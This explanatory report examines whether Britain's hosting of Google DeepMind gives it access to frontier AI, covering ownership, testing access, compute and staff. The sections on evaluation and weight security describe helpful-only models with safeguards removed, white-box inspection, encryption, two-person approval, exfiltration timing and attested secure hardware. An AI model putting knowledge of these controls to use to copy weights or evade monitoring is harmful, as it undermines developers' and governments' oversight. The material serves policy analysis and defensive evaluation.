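# Whether a foreign-owned frontier AI lab gives its host country access to frontier AI

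## What access to frontier AI means, and why the question arises in Britain

Google DeepMind is an artificial intelligence laboratory headquartered in London and owned by Alphabet, Google's California-based parent company. It builds Gemini, the family of general-purpose AI models behind Google's chatbot. In 2025 it had about 6,000 employees, some of them in research centres in the United States, Canada, France, Germany and Switzerland. Britain therefore hosts one of the world's leading AI labs, but a foreign company owns what the lab makes. Whether this gives the British state anything that a country without such a lab could not get by other means depends a good deal on what counts as "access" to AI.

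### How a London lab came to have an American owner

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in November 2010. The company needed a rich backer to pay its researchers and supply compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power used for AI. Facebook and Elon Musk showed interest. Google bought it in January 2014 for a price that press reports put between $400 million and $650 million.

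Google's purchase of DeepMind drew little notice in British politics. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, recounts in a 2024 essay on British industrial policy that the government made no formal statement. DeepMind came up once in Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, in the year of the sale, during a House of Lords discussion of research spending some months after the deal. It was 2018 before the investor Ian Hogarth asked in public whether the government should have blocked the deal, and whether it might still buy the lab back. By DeepMind's own account, which the essay also records, the London lab sold partly to get access to Google's compute.

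For nine years DeepMind remained a fairly separate unit of Google, and its executives pressed for more autonomy. That effort ended in April 2023, when Google merged the lab with Google Brain, its own AI research division, to form Google DeepMind.

Google DeepMind's headquarters are still in London, in a new building at King's Cross since the summer of 2026, but their location is now a weaker guide to who makes the lab's decisions. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive to become the lab's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini, and he reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Kavukcuoglu had moved to Google's base in Mountain View, California, within the previous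 year, and oversight of Gemini moved with him, according to Constantin (2026, *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*). Employees told Fortune (2026) that the reshuffle shifted power back to Mountain View.

### Models, weights and machines

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), an article on what export controls mean for countries that rely on foreign AI, gives Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, SpaceXAI's Grok and Google's Gemini as examples. Developers train such a model by running vast amounts of text, code and images through a program and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its outputs. The final numbers, called weights, are stored in a file that can be copied like any other.

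Training is the expensive part of frontier AI. *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), a policy brief from ai@cam at the University of Cambridge, reports that an advanced model cost more than £1 billion to train in 2025. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the cost of staying at the leading edge grows by a factor of two to three and a half every year, and that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for frontier systems.

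Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing that training took, though a service with millions of users still fills data centres. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can do inference without asking permission. Everybody else sends requests over the internet to machines that the developer or its cloud partners control, and has access only while those machines keep responding. Woodward and Rogoyski base their advice to smaller countries on the difference between training and inference. They think a medium-sized state can realistically control inference but not train models at the leaders' pace.

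Britain is also an odd case in their classification. They divide the world into "producer states", in practice the United States and China, and "dependent states", which are all the others, to varying degrees. But they describe losing access as a danger for every state that does not host a frontier developer, and Britain hosts one even though they don't count it as a producer.

### The ladder of access

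People use "access" for very different arrangements. A civil servant with a chatbot subscription has access, and so does a government scientist who can look inside an unreleased model. The forms of access below run from weakest to strongest.

| Rung | What the state can do with it | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Buying the public service | Use the released model in offices, hospitals and security teams, on the seller's terms | The company, or its government by legal order |
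| 2. Early or priority use | Put a new model in the hands of chosen researchers before others have it, or give them more of it | The company, usually at its own discretion, or its government |
| 3. Pre-release testing | Find out what a model can do, including harm, before the public gets it | The company, by not handing over the next model, or its government |
| 4. Deeper technical access | Fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen data) or inspect its internal workings | The company, which can close the connection, or its government |
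| 5. Running an independent copy | Keep using the model through a dispute | Nobody outside, though the supply of newer versions can stop |
| 6. Deciding what is trained next | Set the aims, safeguards and timing of future models | Whoever owns the lab and pays for the compute |

Customers of the public service have less protection than an ordinary contract suggests. They can usually claim something if the supplier fails to deliver, but Woodward and Rogoyski point out that they usually have no contractual remedy if the supplier's government orders it to withdraw the service, since the supplier has not failed and cannot fix the problem.

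Early use runs over the same kind of connection, so the state's gain is time, which can help in cyber defence. Woodward and Rogoyski cite figures that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave in March 2026 for a simulated attack on a company network. The best model on public sale could by then get through more than half of the attack, while its counterpart of a year and a half before had barely got started. A full attempt cost about £65. A defender who can use the next model two months before attackers do can spend those months patching.

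Pre-release testing varies widely in how much access outside testers get. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies this access by how far testers can get into the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. The shallowest level is black-box access, where the tester types requests and reads the outputs. What testers can learn this way depends heavily on the model's safeguards. Public models are trained to refuse dangerous requests, and separate filters block others, so a tester who meets a refusal may not know whether the model could help with a weapon if the safeguards were removed. Companies can avoid this problem by supplying a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, and by switching the filters off.

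The time allowed for testing matters as much. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models by voluntary arrangement, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time testers can try familiar attacks and run standard benchmarks, but they can seldom design new tests or rerun the ones that failed.

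Charnock and colleagues call the first level of deeper technical access grey-box. The tester might fine-tune the model on dangerous material to see what it is capable of, or read the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. With full, or white-box, access, the tester can view and change the model's internal states while it runs, and can choose the goal of any further training. Such methods find hidden abilities that ordinary questioning misses. Companies worry about these methods because a tester can work out a model's size and design from its probabilities and, with full access, might reconstruct some of the weights.

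So even the deepest inspection need not require a developer to hand over the model. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes a compromise called "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators can run any process they like on the model without copying its parameters. A government scientist could examine every part of Gemini on Google's servers and still be unable to run it once the inspection ended. Few outsiders currently get this much access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), third parties often have only black-box access, at the developer's discretion.

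The big step on the ladder is to an independent copy, which requires the weights, enough chips to run them, and a setup in which no outsider can turn the model off. A server in Manchester that needs a regular authorisation signal from California would not qualify. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, do qualify, and DeepMind publishes a family of them called Gemma. But Gemma is open to every country equally, so Britain gains no extra access to it by hosting the lab, and Google does not release the weights of Gemini.

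Open-weight models also trail the frontier. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Woodward and Rogoyski report that one test used 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of them, while the most capable closed models did so on about twenty. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so the gap reflects raw ability, and an ordinary customer would not have seen all of it. An independent copy of any model also stops improving once it is cut off from updates, and at the pace the cyber security centre measured, it would look old within a year or two.

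A state can have every other form of access to frontier AI without being able to decide what a lab develops next. At Google DeepMind, Alphabet's management makes that decision.

### Two views of what the lab is worth

One view is that a lab based in Britain is a national asset, whoever owns it. Its researchers live in London, so officials can meet them and hear early where the work is heading. Some of them later move to universities, start companies or join the government. A firm with a large British workforce also has reasons to stay on good terms with the British state. Government policy leans towards this view. One of the three objectives ai@cam lists for the Sovereign AI Unit, a government body with up to £500 million to spend, is to make Britain the "partner of choice" for frontier AI companies. The Cambridge brief criticises much British policy, but it also counts the presence of major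 international AI companies among the country's strengths. It says that having the vaccine maker AstraZeneca in Britain helped when other countries restricted exports during the pandemic.

The same brief notes a problem with that comparison: a foreign supplier can disrupt AI remotely and instantly. A vaccine factory has the doses in the building, but whether an AI lab's offices contain anything comparable depends on where the model weights and chips are.

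Turobov (2025) states the opposing view clearly in *What does AI sovereignty for the UK involve?*, a post published in October by the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge. Turobov describes a "DeepMind pattern" in which Britain produces first-rate research, lacks the infrastructure to scale it up, and sees it go to a foreign buyer, which leaves the country with "influence but not sovereign control". Turobov cares about who controls a technology, wherever it comes from. In this view, a government that can only use AI under one vendor's terms of service has "rented access", and people elsewhere can revise those terms. Turobov says Britain clearly has advanced AI, but complains that the country cannot audit the systems its public services use or enforce conditions on the firms that supply them.

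The AI Now Institute reaches a similar conclusion from a more sceptical position. Its essay reports that Britain had 7.2 per cent of citations in the top 100 recent AI papers with DeepMind included, and 1.9 per cent without it. Supporters of the first view could use these figures to show how much the lab brings. The institute uses them to show how narrow Britain's position is, since Silicon Valley's boardrooms overwhelmingly set the direction of the work. It also disagrees that the 2014 sale was the original mistake. American venture capitalists had invested in DeepMind from early on, and the institute doubts that the lab was ever truly independent, so buying it back would not have solved much.

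The case for the lab as an asset is mostly about early use, testing and technical access, while Turobov is mostly concerned with control, so someone could accept both positions. The two sides disagree mainly over whether such access is worth much if another government can take it away.

### Evidence that would separate them

If hosting a frontier lab matters, Britain should get more access than countries without one. But Britain also has AISI, a close intelligence alliance with the United States and a large market, and any of these might explain special treatment. A cleaner comparison is whether AISI gets earlier or deeper access to Gemini than to the models of companies based in San Francisco, since this keeps the tester the same and varies the lab. AISI briefly tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, so a lab's headquarters need not be in Britain for AISI to get early access. OpenAI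 and Anthropic also joined Google DeepMind in pledging early access in 2023. The lab's presence could still give Britain longer testing periods, access with fewer safeguards or more candid technical information.

Both sides expect access in friendly times, so the question is whether it would survive a dispute. Governments have long planned for losing access before any dispute arises. Woodward and Rogoyski give the example of satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, and Europe, though an ally, paid for its own system, Galileo.

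The dispute over frontier AI has already begun. *Locked in*, a paper on digital sovereignty from the British think tank IPPR, reports that the United States has asked labs to hold back new models from AISI. In June 2026, an American licensing order led Anthropic, which has its headquarters in San Francisco, to switch off its two most advanced models worldwide. The order is good evidence of what a parent company's government can do, but much weaker evidence of whether a London headquarters would have made any difference.

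## Who holds the weights and the compute

Whether a London headquarters would help in a dispute like the one in June 2026 depends partly on what Google keeps in Britain. Researchers at King's Cross can work on Gemini even if the weights, the chips and the legal title are elsewhere. Google publishes some of the details, and the best evidence for the rest is in company accounts and product pages, which are incomplete.

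### Where Google trains Gemini

Google trains Gemini on Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), chips it designs itself. Most other AI companies rely on chips from Nvidia. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, Google's short public description of the model it released in November 2025, mentions pods, large clusters of TPUs that share the work of training. Marin (2025), in *Google challenges Nvidia*, reports Google's confirmation that it trained Gemini 3 Pro entirely on TPUs, and that the finished model also ran only on TPUs at the time. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) also listed TPUs as the training hardware for a robotics model based on Gemini 3.5 Flash.

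It is harder to find out where these chips are. Data Center Dynamics reported that Google trained the first Gemini across several data centres, but Google has not said which countries host the training of its current models. The United States is the most likely location. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites 2025 figures from the research group Epoch AI that put the country's share of the world's AI cluster performance at about three-quarters. This evidence is indirect, and part of a training run could have taken place in Europe without outsiders knowing.

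### Which company owns the model

The lab's main British company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, is formally a contractor to the rest of Alphabet. According to its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, its entire turnover of £1,325 million came from fees for research and development it did for other Alphabet companies. Other Alphabet companies also employ its workforce. Google LLC, an American company in the group, has promised to cover DeepMind's debts if necessary. Google UK, another British company in the group, also earns its income from services to the rest of Alphabet, including marketing as well as research.

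The accounts show very little machinery. The company's fixed assets were worth £1.3 million at the end of 2024, including only £176,000 of physical equipment. It used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of energy over the year, an average of less than one megawatt. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips, the usual unit of frontier computing in 2026, needs 130 to 180 megawatts, so it would use as much energy in about two days as DeepMind used in the year. The British company doesn't seem to have bought such machines since. Its payment filing for the first half of 2026 reports about £15 million paid to suppliers (DeepMind, 2026).

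These figures make it very unlikely that the British company owns the computers on which Gemini was trained. They don't show where those computers are, because the company counts only the energy used by operations it controls. A Google data centre next door to the London office would be left out if another Alphabet company ran it.

The accounts are less help in determining who owns the weights. DeepMind records research spending as an expense in the year it occurs, so a model worth billions would not appear on its balance sheet even if the company owned it outright. The other group companies pay for the research, which would be consistent with their owning the results, but the agreements between the companies are not public. IPqwery's patent listing, *DeepMind Technologies Limited*, names the British company as joint owner of a 2025 application for a training method, together with an American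 company called GDM Holding LLC. This is some evidence that the British company keeps part of the intellectual property, but a patent on a training method does not give its holder the weights of a model made with it.

Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union, names a third company, Google Ireland Limited, as the provider of the Gemini 3 Pro family. A provider in this sense answers to European regulators for a model on the EU market but need not own the weights.

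It is not clear from the public record which company legally owns Gemini's weights. This hardly matters in everyday business, since Alphabet controls the whole group and can move rights between its companies. But it could matter a lot in a legal dispute, where a British court would want to know whether the company before it had anything to hand over.

### Copies in British data centres

Some versions of Gemini run in Britain. Google first offered to process requests inside the country with Gemini 1.5 Flash, according to its *Data residency for machine learning processing to be made available*. It extended the offer to Gemini 2.5 Flash in 2025, according to ITPro's *Google Cloud announces new data residency flexibility for UK firms*. In 2026 Google Cloud promised the same for Gemini 3.5 Flash by late June, for "sensitive sovereign use cases". A chip can run a model only if the weights are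 in its memory or stored close by, so if Google processes these requests in Britain, there must be copies of the weights there.

All three announcements are about Flash models, Google's faster and cheaper line, and none promises British processing for its most capable model. British processing lets customers use Gemini without sending their data abroad, which a hospital may need for patient records, but it gives them no control over the model. The model runs on Google's machines, and Google DeepMind's model card for *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) says users need no particular hardware or software.

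Google Cloud lists processing guarantees for the United Kingdom and ten other countries, including Brazil, India, Japan and South Korea. Most of those ten have no large Google DeepMind office. Google presumably puts machines where it has customers with strict data rules, and it would probably offer processing in Britain even if DeepMind had never existed.

### Why a local copy can stay locked

A company with thousands of researchers doesn't have to give them the weights, and the usual precautions for protecting the weights rely on this. Most of the researchers' work is starting training runs, sending requests to a model and reading the results, all of which they can do through internal tools without access to the file.

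The company encrypts the weights and keeps the decryption key on a separate system. Only a few people may request the file. A second authorised person must approve each request, so that one bribed or careless employee cannot release the weights alone, and the system records who asked, who approved and what happened next. The file's size also helps, because a 2.8-terabyte model takes more than six hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, which gives an alarm plenty of time to go off.

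Ordinary encryption doesn't protect the weights while they are in use, because the chip must decrypt them to calculate with them. Someone who controls the machine at that moment might copy them from its memory. Newer chips can prevent this with a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose memory the machine's operators cannot read. Before the chip gets the decryption key, it sends a signed statement of which software it is running, a step called attestation. The key system checks the statement and releases the key only if the software is the approved version.

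Gomes lists these techniques among the defences against model theft, along with chips that verify their own location for export control. Gomes would like governments to use such hardware to make open-weight models safer. But the same hardware also lets an owner put a model in another country's data centre without giving that country a usable copy, and a location check could restrict the model to places the owner's government approves of.

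If the law allowed it, British officials could enter a data centre near London where Gemini is running and either unplug the machines or leave them on. Unplugging them would erase the decrypted weights from memory and leave an encrypted file on the disks. If the machines stayed on, the model might keep answering for a while, until the software needed a new key, an update or a working login system, any of which could be in California. Google's engineers could also shut the service down remotely before the officials reached the machines.

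To use even an unencrypted file, the officials would need Google's software for running the model and a description of its design, or a team able to reconstruct both. They would also need suitable chips. British public machines mostly don't have TPUs, and converting the model to run on other chips could take months without Google's help.

Google has not disclosed how many of its staff can reach Gemini's weights or where the keys are kept. It might protect its British copies less thoroughly, but it would be strange for a company to guard a file worth billions of dollars from its own staff and leave it open to anyone with access to the building. A contract for a sealed installation that the customer runs itself would change this, because the company would have agreed in advance to give up some control.

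### What it costs to run a copy, and to train the next one

Suppose Britain did have the weights of a frontier-sized model. Google does not publish Gemini's size, but Moonshot AI says its open-weight Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights.

At one byte per parameter, the file takes up 2.8 terabytes. One common Nvidia chip, the H200, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill at least 20 chips (2,800 / 141 = 19.9). The model also needs working memory for each conversation. Nvidia's chips usually come in servers of eight, so the practical minimum is three servers with 24 chips in total, which leaves 584 gigabytes spare. Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve the number of chips needed for the weights, usually with some loss of quality, while using two bytes would double the number of chips.

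Woodward and Rogoyski put the capital cost of a 100,000-chip cluster at $3 billion to $5 billion. That is $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, so 24 chips cost roughly $1 million. Their share of the cluster's power would be at most about 40 kilowatts, which an office building can supply. For comparison, Google DeepMind's open-weight *Gemma 4 31B* has about 31 billion parameters and fits on a single chip.

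One copy is not enough to serve a government. Suppose the 24 chips running one copy can handle 200 requests at a time, which leaves just under three gigabytes of working memory per request. The real number depends heavily on the software and the length of the requests. If half a million officials use the model, roughly the size of the British civil service, and one in fifty is waiting for an answer at any moment, there are 10,000 simultaneous requests, which take 50 copies to handle.

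Agents, which work through long tasks on their own, need much more computing power because each one can use its share of the chips all day. If one official in ten had an agent running constantly, the government would need 250 copies of the model.

| Use | Chips | Capital cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of a model the size of Kimi K3 | 24 | $0.7–1.2 million | 31–43 kilowatts |
| Chat service for half a million officials | 1,200 | $36–60 million | about 2 megawatts |
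| Constant agents for one official in ten | 6,000 | $180–300 million | 8–11 megawatts |
| Cluster for training a successor | 100,000 | $3–5 billion | 130–180 megawatts |

These figures are rough, and a small buyer might pay more per chip, but they are consistent with Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate that national control of inference costs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Heavier use would cost more. Running an agent for each of the half-million officials would take 60,000 chips, which is hardware on nearly the same scale as training the model requires.

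The cluster needed to train a successor model costs thousands of times as much as the hardware needed to run a single copy. Research staff add to the expense, accounting for a quarter to a half of the cost of developing a frontier model, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Clusters can also be much larger than 100,000 chips. They write that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has about 550,000, with plans for a million, and that a one-gigawatt data centre costs close to $40 billion.

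Isambard-AI in Bristol, Britain's most powerful public AI machine when it opened fully in July 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips with 96 gigabytes of memory each. A copy of Kimi K3 with a similar amount of spare memory would need about 36 chips, so the whole machine could hold about 150 copies. On the assumptions above, that is three times as many as the chat service would need, but too few for the 50,000 agents. Using the whole machine this way would also mean turning away the scientists for whom the government built it.

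Isambard-AI is far too small to train a successor. The cluster that Woodward and Rogoyski describe has 18 times as many chips, and they are newer. The British government announced in 2025 that it would expand public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. Twenty machines like Isambard-AI would have about 109,000 chips, roughly matching one frontier cluster of 2026, but they would arrive four years later and be shared among many users. Colossus 2 already has five times as many chips.

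Britain has, or could easily buy, enough chips to run a frontier model for its most important public services. To run an independent copy of Gemini, it would still need the weights and permission to use them. Training a successor would also require machines that Britain doesn't have.

### How fast a copy goes out of date

The dates on Google DeepMind's *Model cards* suggest how quickly an independent copy of Gemini would fall behind. The card for Gemini 3 Pro is dated 18 November 2025, the one for Gemini 3.1 Pro three months later, and the one for Gemini 4 Argon 13 October 2026. (Some of these may be the dates of later updates.) New Flash versions came faster. Google had promised British processing of Gemini 3.5 Flash by late June 2026. The card for Gemini 3.6 Flash appeared on 21 July, and versions 3.7 and 3.8 had followed by 2 September. A copy of 3.5 Flash frozen at the end of June would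 have been three versions behind in little more than two months.

Tests of hacking skill give a better idea of how much a lag matters than version numbers do, because a company can release a new model with only small improvements. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in the National Cyber Security Centre's simulated attack, the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best one from eighteen months earlier.

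A moderate gap in skill between models can also become a large gap in results, because a long task fails if any essential step fails. The British and American government testers had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network that would take a human expert about twenty hours to break into. Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, and the leading American models got to 28.5. But Kimi K3 finished the attack in only one of ten attempts, while the best closed models finished six or seven times out of ten. A defender using an old model would have the same problem with long tasks such as finding and repairing flaws across a whole network.

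AI development may well speed up. In Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (30 November 2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu says that advances in AI's ability to improve AI are speeding up Google's development. If he is right, a copy of a model's weights frozen in 2027 will fall behind faster than one frozen in 2026.

An old copy of a model can still do everything it did when it was new. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that much defensive work, such as sorting through security logs and deciding which flaws to patch first, does not need the best model available. A health service that uses AI to draft letters could carry on with a two-year-old model for some time. For uses like these, a frozen copy protects well against a sudden cut-off.

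But a copy of Gemini held as insurance becomes easier to replace as it ages. Woodward and Rogoyski write that better algorithms halve the computing needed to reach a given level of ability about every eight months. At that rate, training an equally good model after two years would take about an eighth of the original computing, even without better chips. By then Britain might well be able to download an open-weight model of the same standard. The copy would be most useful in the first year or so of a dispute, while Britain had nothing else as good.

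### What machines in Britain are worth

Google's machines in Britain mostly improve the lowest level of access, which is buying the service Google sells to the public. Because sensitive data can stay in the country, Gemini can be used for some public-sector work that would otherwise have to do without it. British law also applies to the data centre and its staff, which gives the state some leverage over Google.

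Servers in Britain don't give the country an independent copy of the models as long as Google controls the keys, the updates and the accounts. In June 2026, customers who used Anthropic's two withdrawn models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time as everyone else. The American order applied to Anthropic as the supplier, so hosting the models in Britain would not have kept them available.

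Publicly owned computers give the host country more secure access to compute, because nobody abroad can shut them off by revoking an access key. Isambard-AI could keep running Kimi K3 during any dispute with Washington. It could keep running Gemini only if Google had already handed over the weights, and hosting DeepMind has not so far given Britain a right to them.

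## What the lab's local staff give the host state

Britain has no right to Gemini's weights, but many of the people who know how to build such a model live and work in London. They would keep that knowledge even if Google restricted access to the weights, and British employment law protects them. It is less clear what they could do for Britain if Google or the American government objected.

### Why having the researchers is not having the model

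Sceptics argue that Britain collects taxes from Google's AI researchers in London and gains a pool of experts, but that nobody in London gets a model at any stage unless Google chooses to hand it over. On their account, the researchers think of better ways to train a model and write the code to try them, but they have to test those ideas on Google's machines, first in small experiments and then at full scale. Google's managers divide those machines between projects, so they decide which ideas get a proper trial. When a model is finished, Google decides whether to release it, to whom and on what terms.

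Turobov's "DeepMind pattern" is a short version of this argument. The AI Now Institute puts more weight on compute. It reports that Britain had 1.4 per cent of the world's computing capacity in 2023 and ranked tenth, down from third in 2005. The institute argues that the shortage leaves British firms dependent on companies that rent out computing capacity, and makes selling the business more attractive. It describes DeepMind as a national champion "primarily based in London but owned elsewhere".

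A DeepMind engineer describes Google's control of the machines in similar terms. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), the engineer says Google usually responds to an underperforming project with a huge reorganisation, including "a reallocation of compute and priorities".

Much of the argument would also apply to a British-owned lab. Its researchers wouldn't own the model or the machines either, and the owner could overrule them. Foreign ownership matters because the people who can overrule the London staff are in California and have to obey orders from the US government. Britain can influence those people through the staff only if the staff have some power over the parent company.

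### The failed attempt to win autonomy

DeepMind's own leaders tried for years to get such power. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which draws on a Wall Street Journal story, reports that they proposed several arrangements to Google, including a partial spin-out and a move to a legal structure of the kind that non-profit groups use. Alphabet called off the talks in late April 2021. DeepMind's work would instead go before an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives.

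The managers asked because they thought a single corporation shouldn't control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build, according to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021). Google's reason for refusing is less certain, but Fudzilla presumes that the company wanted to keep control of the technology, which Sundar Pichai had called key to its future and in which Alphabet had invested billions of dollars.

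This is strong evidence for the sceptics, because the people asking were the lab's senior managers, whom Google most needed to keep, and they still failed. A 2026 biography by Sebastian Mallaby, as summarised in Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), suggests one reason their position was weak. The sale had given DeepMind a parent with enormous cash flow, which OpenAI and Anthropic were still trying to find a substitute for. If the lab had left Google, it would have had to find that money elsewhere, or keep taking it from Google and accept some of Google's conditions.

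If DeepMind had succeeded in gaining more autonomy from Google, Britain might have had a lab whose governing body sat in London and could sign agreements without Google's approval. The British government still would not have controlled the lab, and if Google had continued to supply the lab's chips, it could have slowed or stopped the work by withholding them.

### How much of the lab is still in London

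The 2023 merger with Google Brain ended DeepMind's status as a separate lab, but its researchers stayed mostly in London while Brain's stayed in Mountain View. This split complicated decisions and frustrated people in both places, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report. Google has since dealt with the problem by gathering many of Gemini's leaders in California. Koray Kavukcuoglu and Sebastian Borgeaud, who leads an important effort on AI coding, both moved there from Britain.

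*Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026) reports that three anonymous engineers worry that the firewall between the lab and its parent is breaking down. They described a steady "background pressure" for work to go to Mountain View, and one said that Google had been shifting reporting lines away from Demis Hassabis for some time before he stepped down as chief executive. Google disputes all this and says that Hassabis and much of the leadership will stay in London and that the lab will keep its research autonomy. Three engineers are a small sample, and people upset about a reorganisation may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But the moves by Kavukcuoglu and Borgeaud are a matter of record, and both men have senior roles in work on frontier models.

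The best figures for the London workforce come from a union campaign. The Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) gives a count of over 1,000 workers at the London offices. Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) gives 1,200 and treats this as the size of the whole office, which would be a fifth of the roughly 6,000 people the lab employed in 2025. The real share may be higher, because unions count the staff they hope to represent, and Google and the unions have argued about which staff to include. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of reporting by WIRED, says the union would cover about 1,000 people in "product-focused roles", which suggests that it would leave out some researchers.

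It is harder to say how much of the frontier work these people do. Some of them work on Gemini, since union campaigners have talked of withdrawing labour from it. But a headcount wouldn't measure their influence over the model, because a few managers in Mountain View could decide what the next version is for even if many engineers in London wrote much of its code.

### Scarce people

Others answer the sceptics by arguing that people who can build frontier models are very hard to replace, and they cite Google's behaviour as proof. The company has paid large retention and equity bonuses to some DeepMind staff, according to one of Nolan's engineers, and had earlier raised pay while Meta was making aggressive offers to AI researchers. Steinhorn reports that the lab hasn't had layoffs in years and that its human resources team worries a good deal about people leaving. The technology also changes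 so fast that a new recruit may spend months learning to work on a model that Google is about to replace.

Investors also value these people highly. David Silver, a prominent researcher in the London office, left in 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in seed capital, the money a company raises when it starts. Simon Bouton, another veteran of the office, who oversees operational staff, planned to join CuspAI, a London start-up. When people like these stay in Britain, the country keeps some of what they learned while Google was paying them.

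But the same people are free to leave the country or take their knowledge to another American company. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, went to Anthropic in June 2026, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, followed him. All three had worked in London. A researcher who moves to Anthropic's British office still pays British taxes, but an American company still owns the models. Even a new company founded by former staff can keep a tie to the old parent company. Google said it would invest in the company its former chief scientist Jeff Dean was leaving to start, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

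Public bodies get some of the benefit of the lab's local staff by hiring them. Geoffrey Irving, for example, led safety research at DeepMind before he became a research director at AISI. Someone who has helped to train large models knows which questions to ask a company and which of its answers to doubt. But the lab may not need to be in London for this, since AISI has also hired from OpenAI, including Jade Leung, its chief technology officer. A nearby lab makes recruiting easier because people don't have to move, but the institute's budget and reputation probably matter as much.

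Officials might also learn things informally from researchers they know, but Google's contracts make this harder. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who resigned in October 2026, published the lab's employment agreement. It bars staff from sharing negative opinions about DeepMind for life, Steinhorn reports, and Liguori found no other frontier lab with so strict a clause. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that London employees were growing frustrated with such restrictions. A researcher under a contract like this has good reason to be careful in informal conversations with civil servants, especially about bad news.

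### What staff have won by protesting

In 2018 Google employees forced the company out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used its AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 of them signed a petition against the work, and Google did not renew the contract, according to The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract*. Google also published a pledge not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. The Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers, and Computer Weekly cites reports that the American military has since used Maven for targeting in the war with Iran.

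In February 2025 Google dropped the pledge. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. About 600 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed an open letter asking Pichai to reconsider, but the deal went ahead. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at the lab, spent months arguing against such work internally, tried to enlist Jeff Dean, and resigned in June. Google defends the deal as support for national security, and says AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

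Liguori left for similar reasons. She had joined in 2023 to work on making electricity grids more efficient, and came to object to Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel (Biddle, 2026, in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

Other staff in London tried to form a union. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, lists their demands:

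- an end to the use of Google's AI by the American and Israeli militaries
- the return of the weapons pledge
- an independent body to oversee ethics
- a right for each employee to refuse work on moral grounds

The campaign's plans also included "research strikes", in which staff would stop work on products such as Gemini. In a May 2026 ballot that excluded non-members, 98 per cent of the CWU's members at DeepMind voted to seek recognition, which would require Google to negotiate with the union as the staff's representative.

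British law gave the campaign a way to seek union recognition even if Google refused. The company turned down voluntary recognition but agreed to talks through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service. According to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026), the two sides then had 20 working days to negotiate, which they could extend. If talks failed, the unions could go to the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent public body that can order recognition. The CWU and its partner, Unite, did so on 12 November. The committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) records their earlier application about Google UK, but the company still had no recognised union in May 2026. Staff expect a ballot in the coming months.

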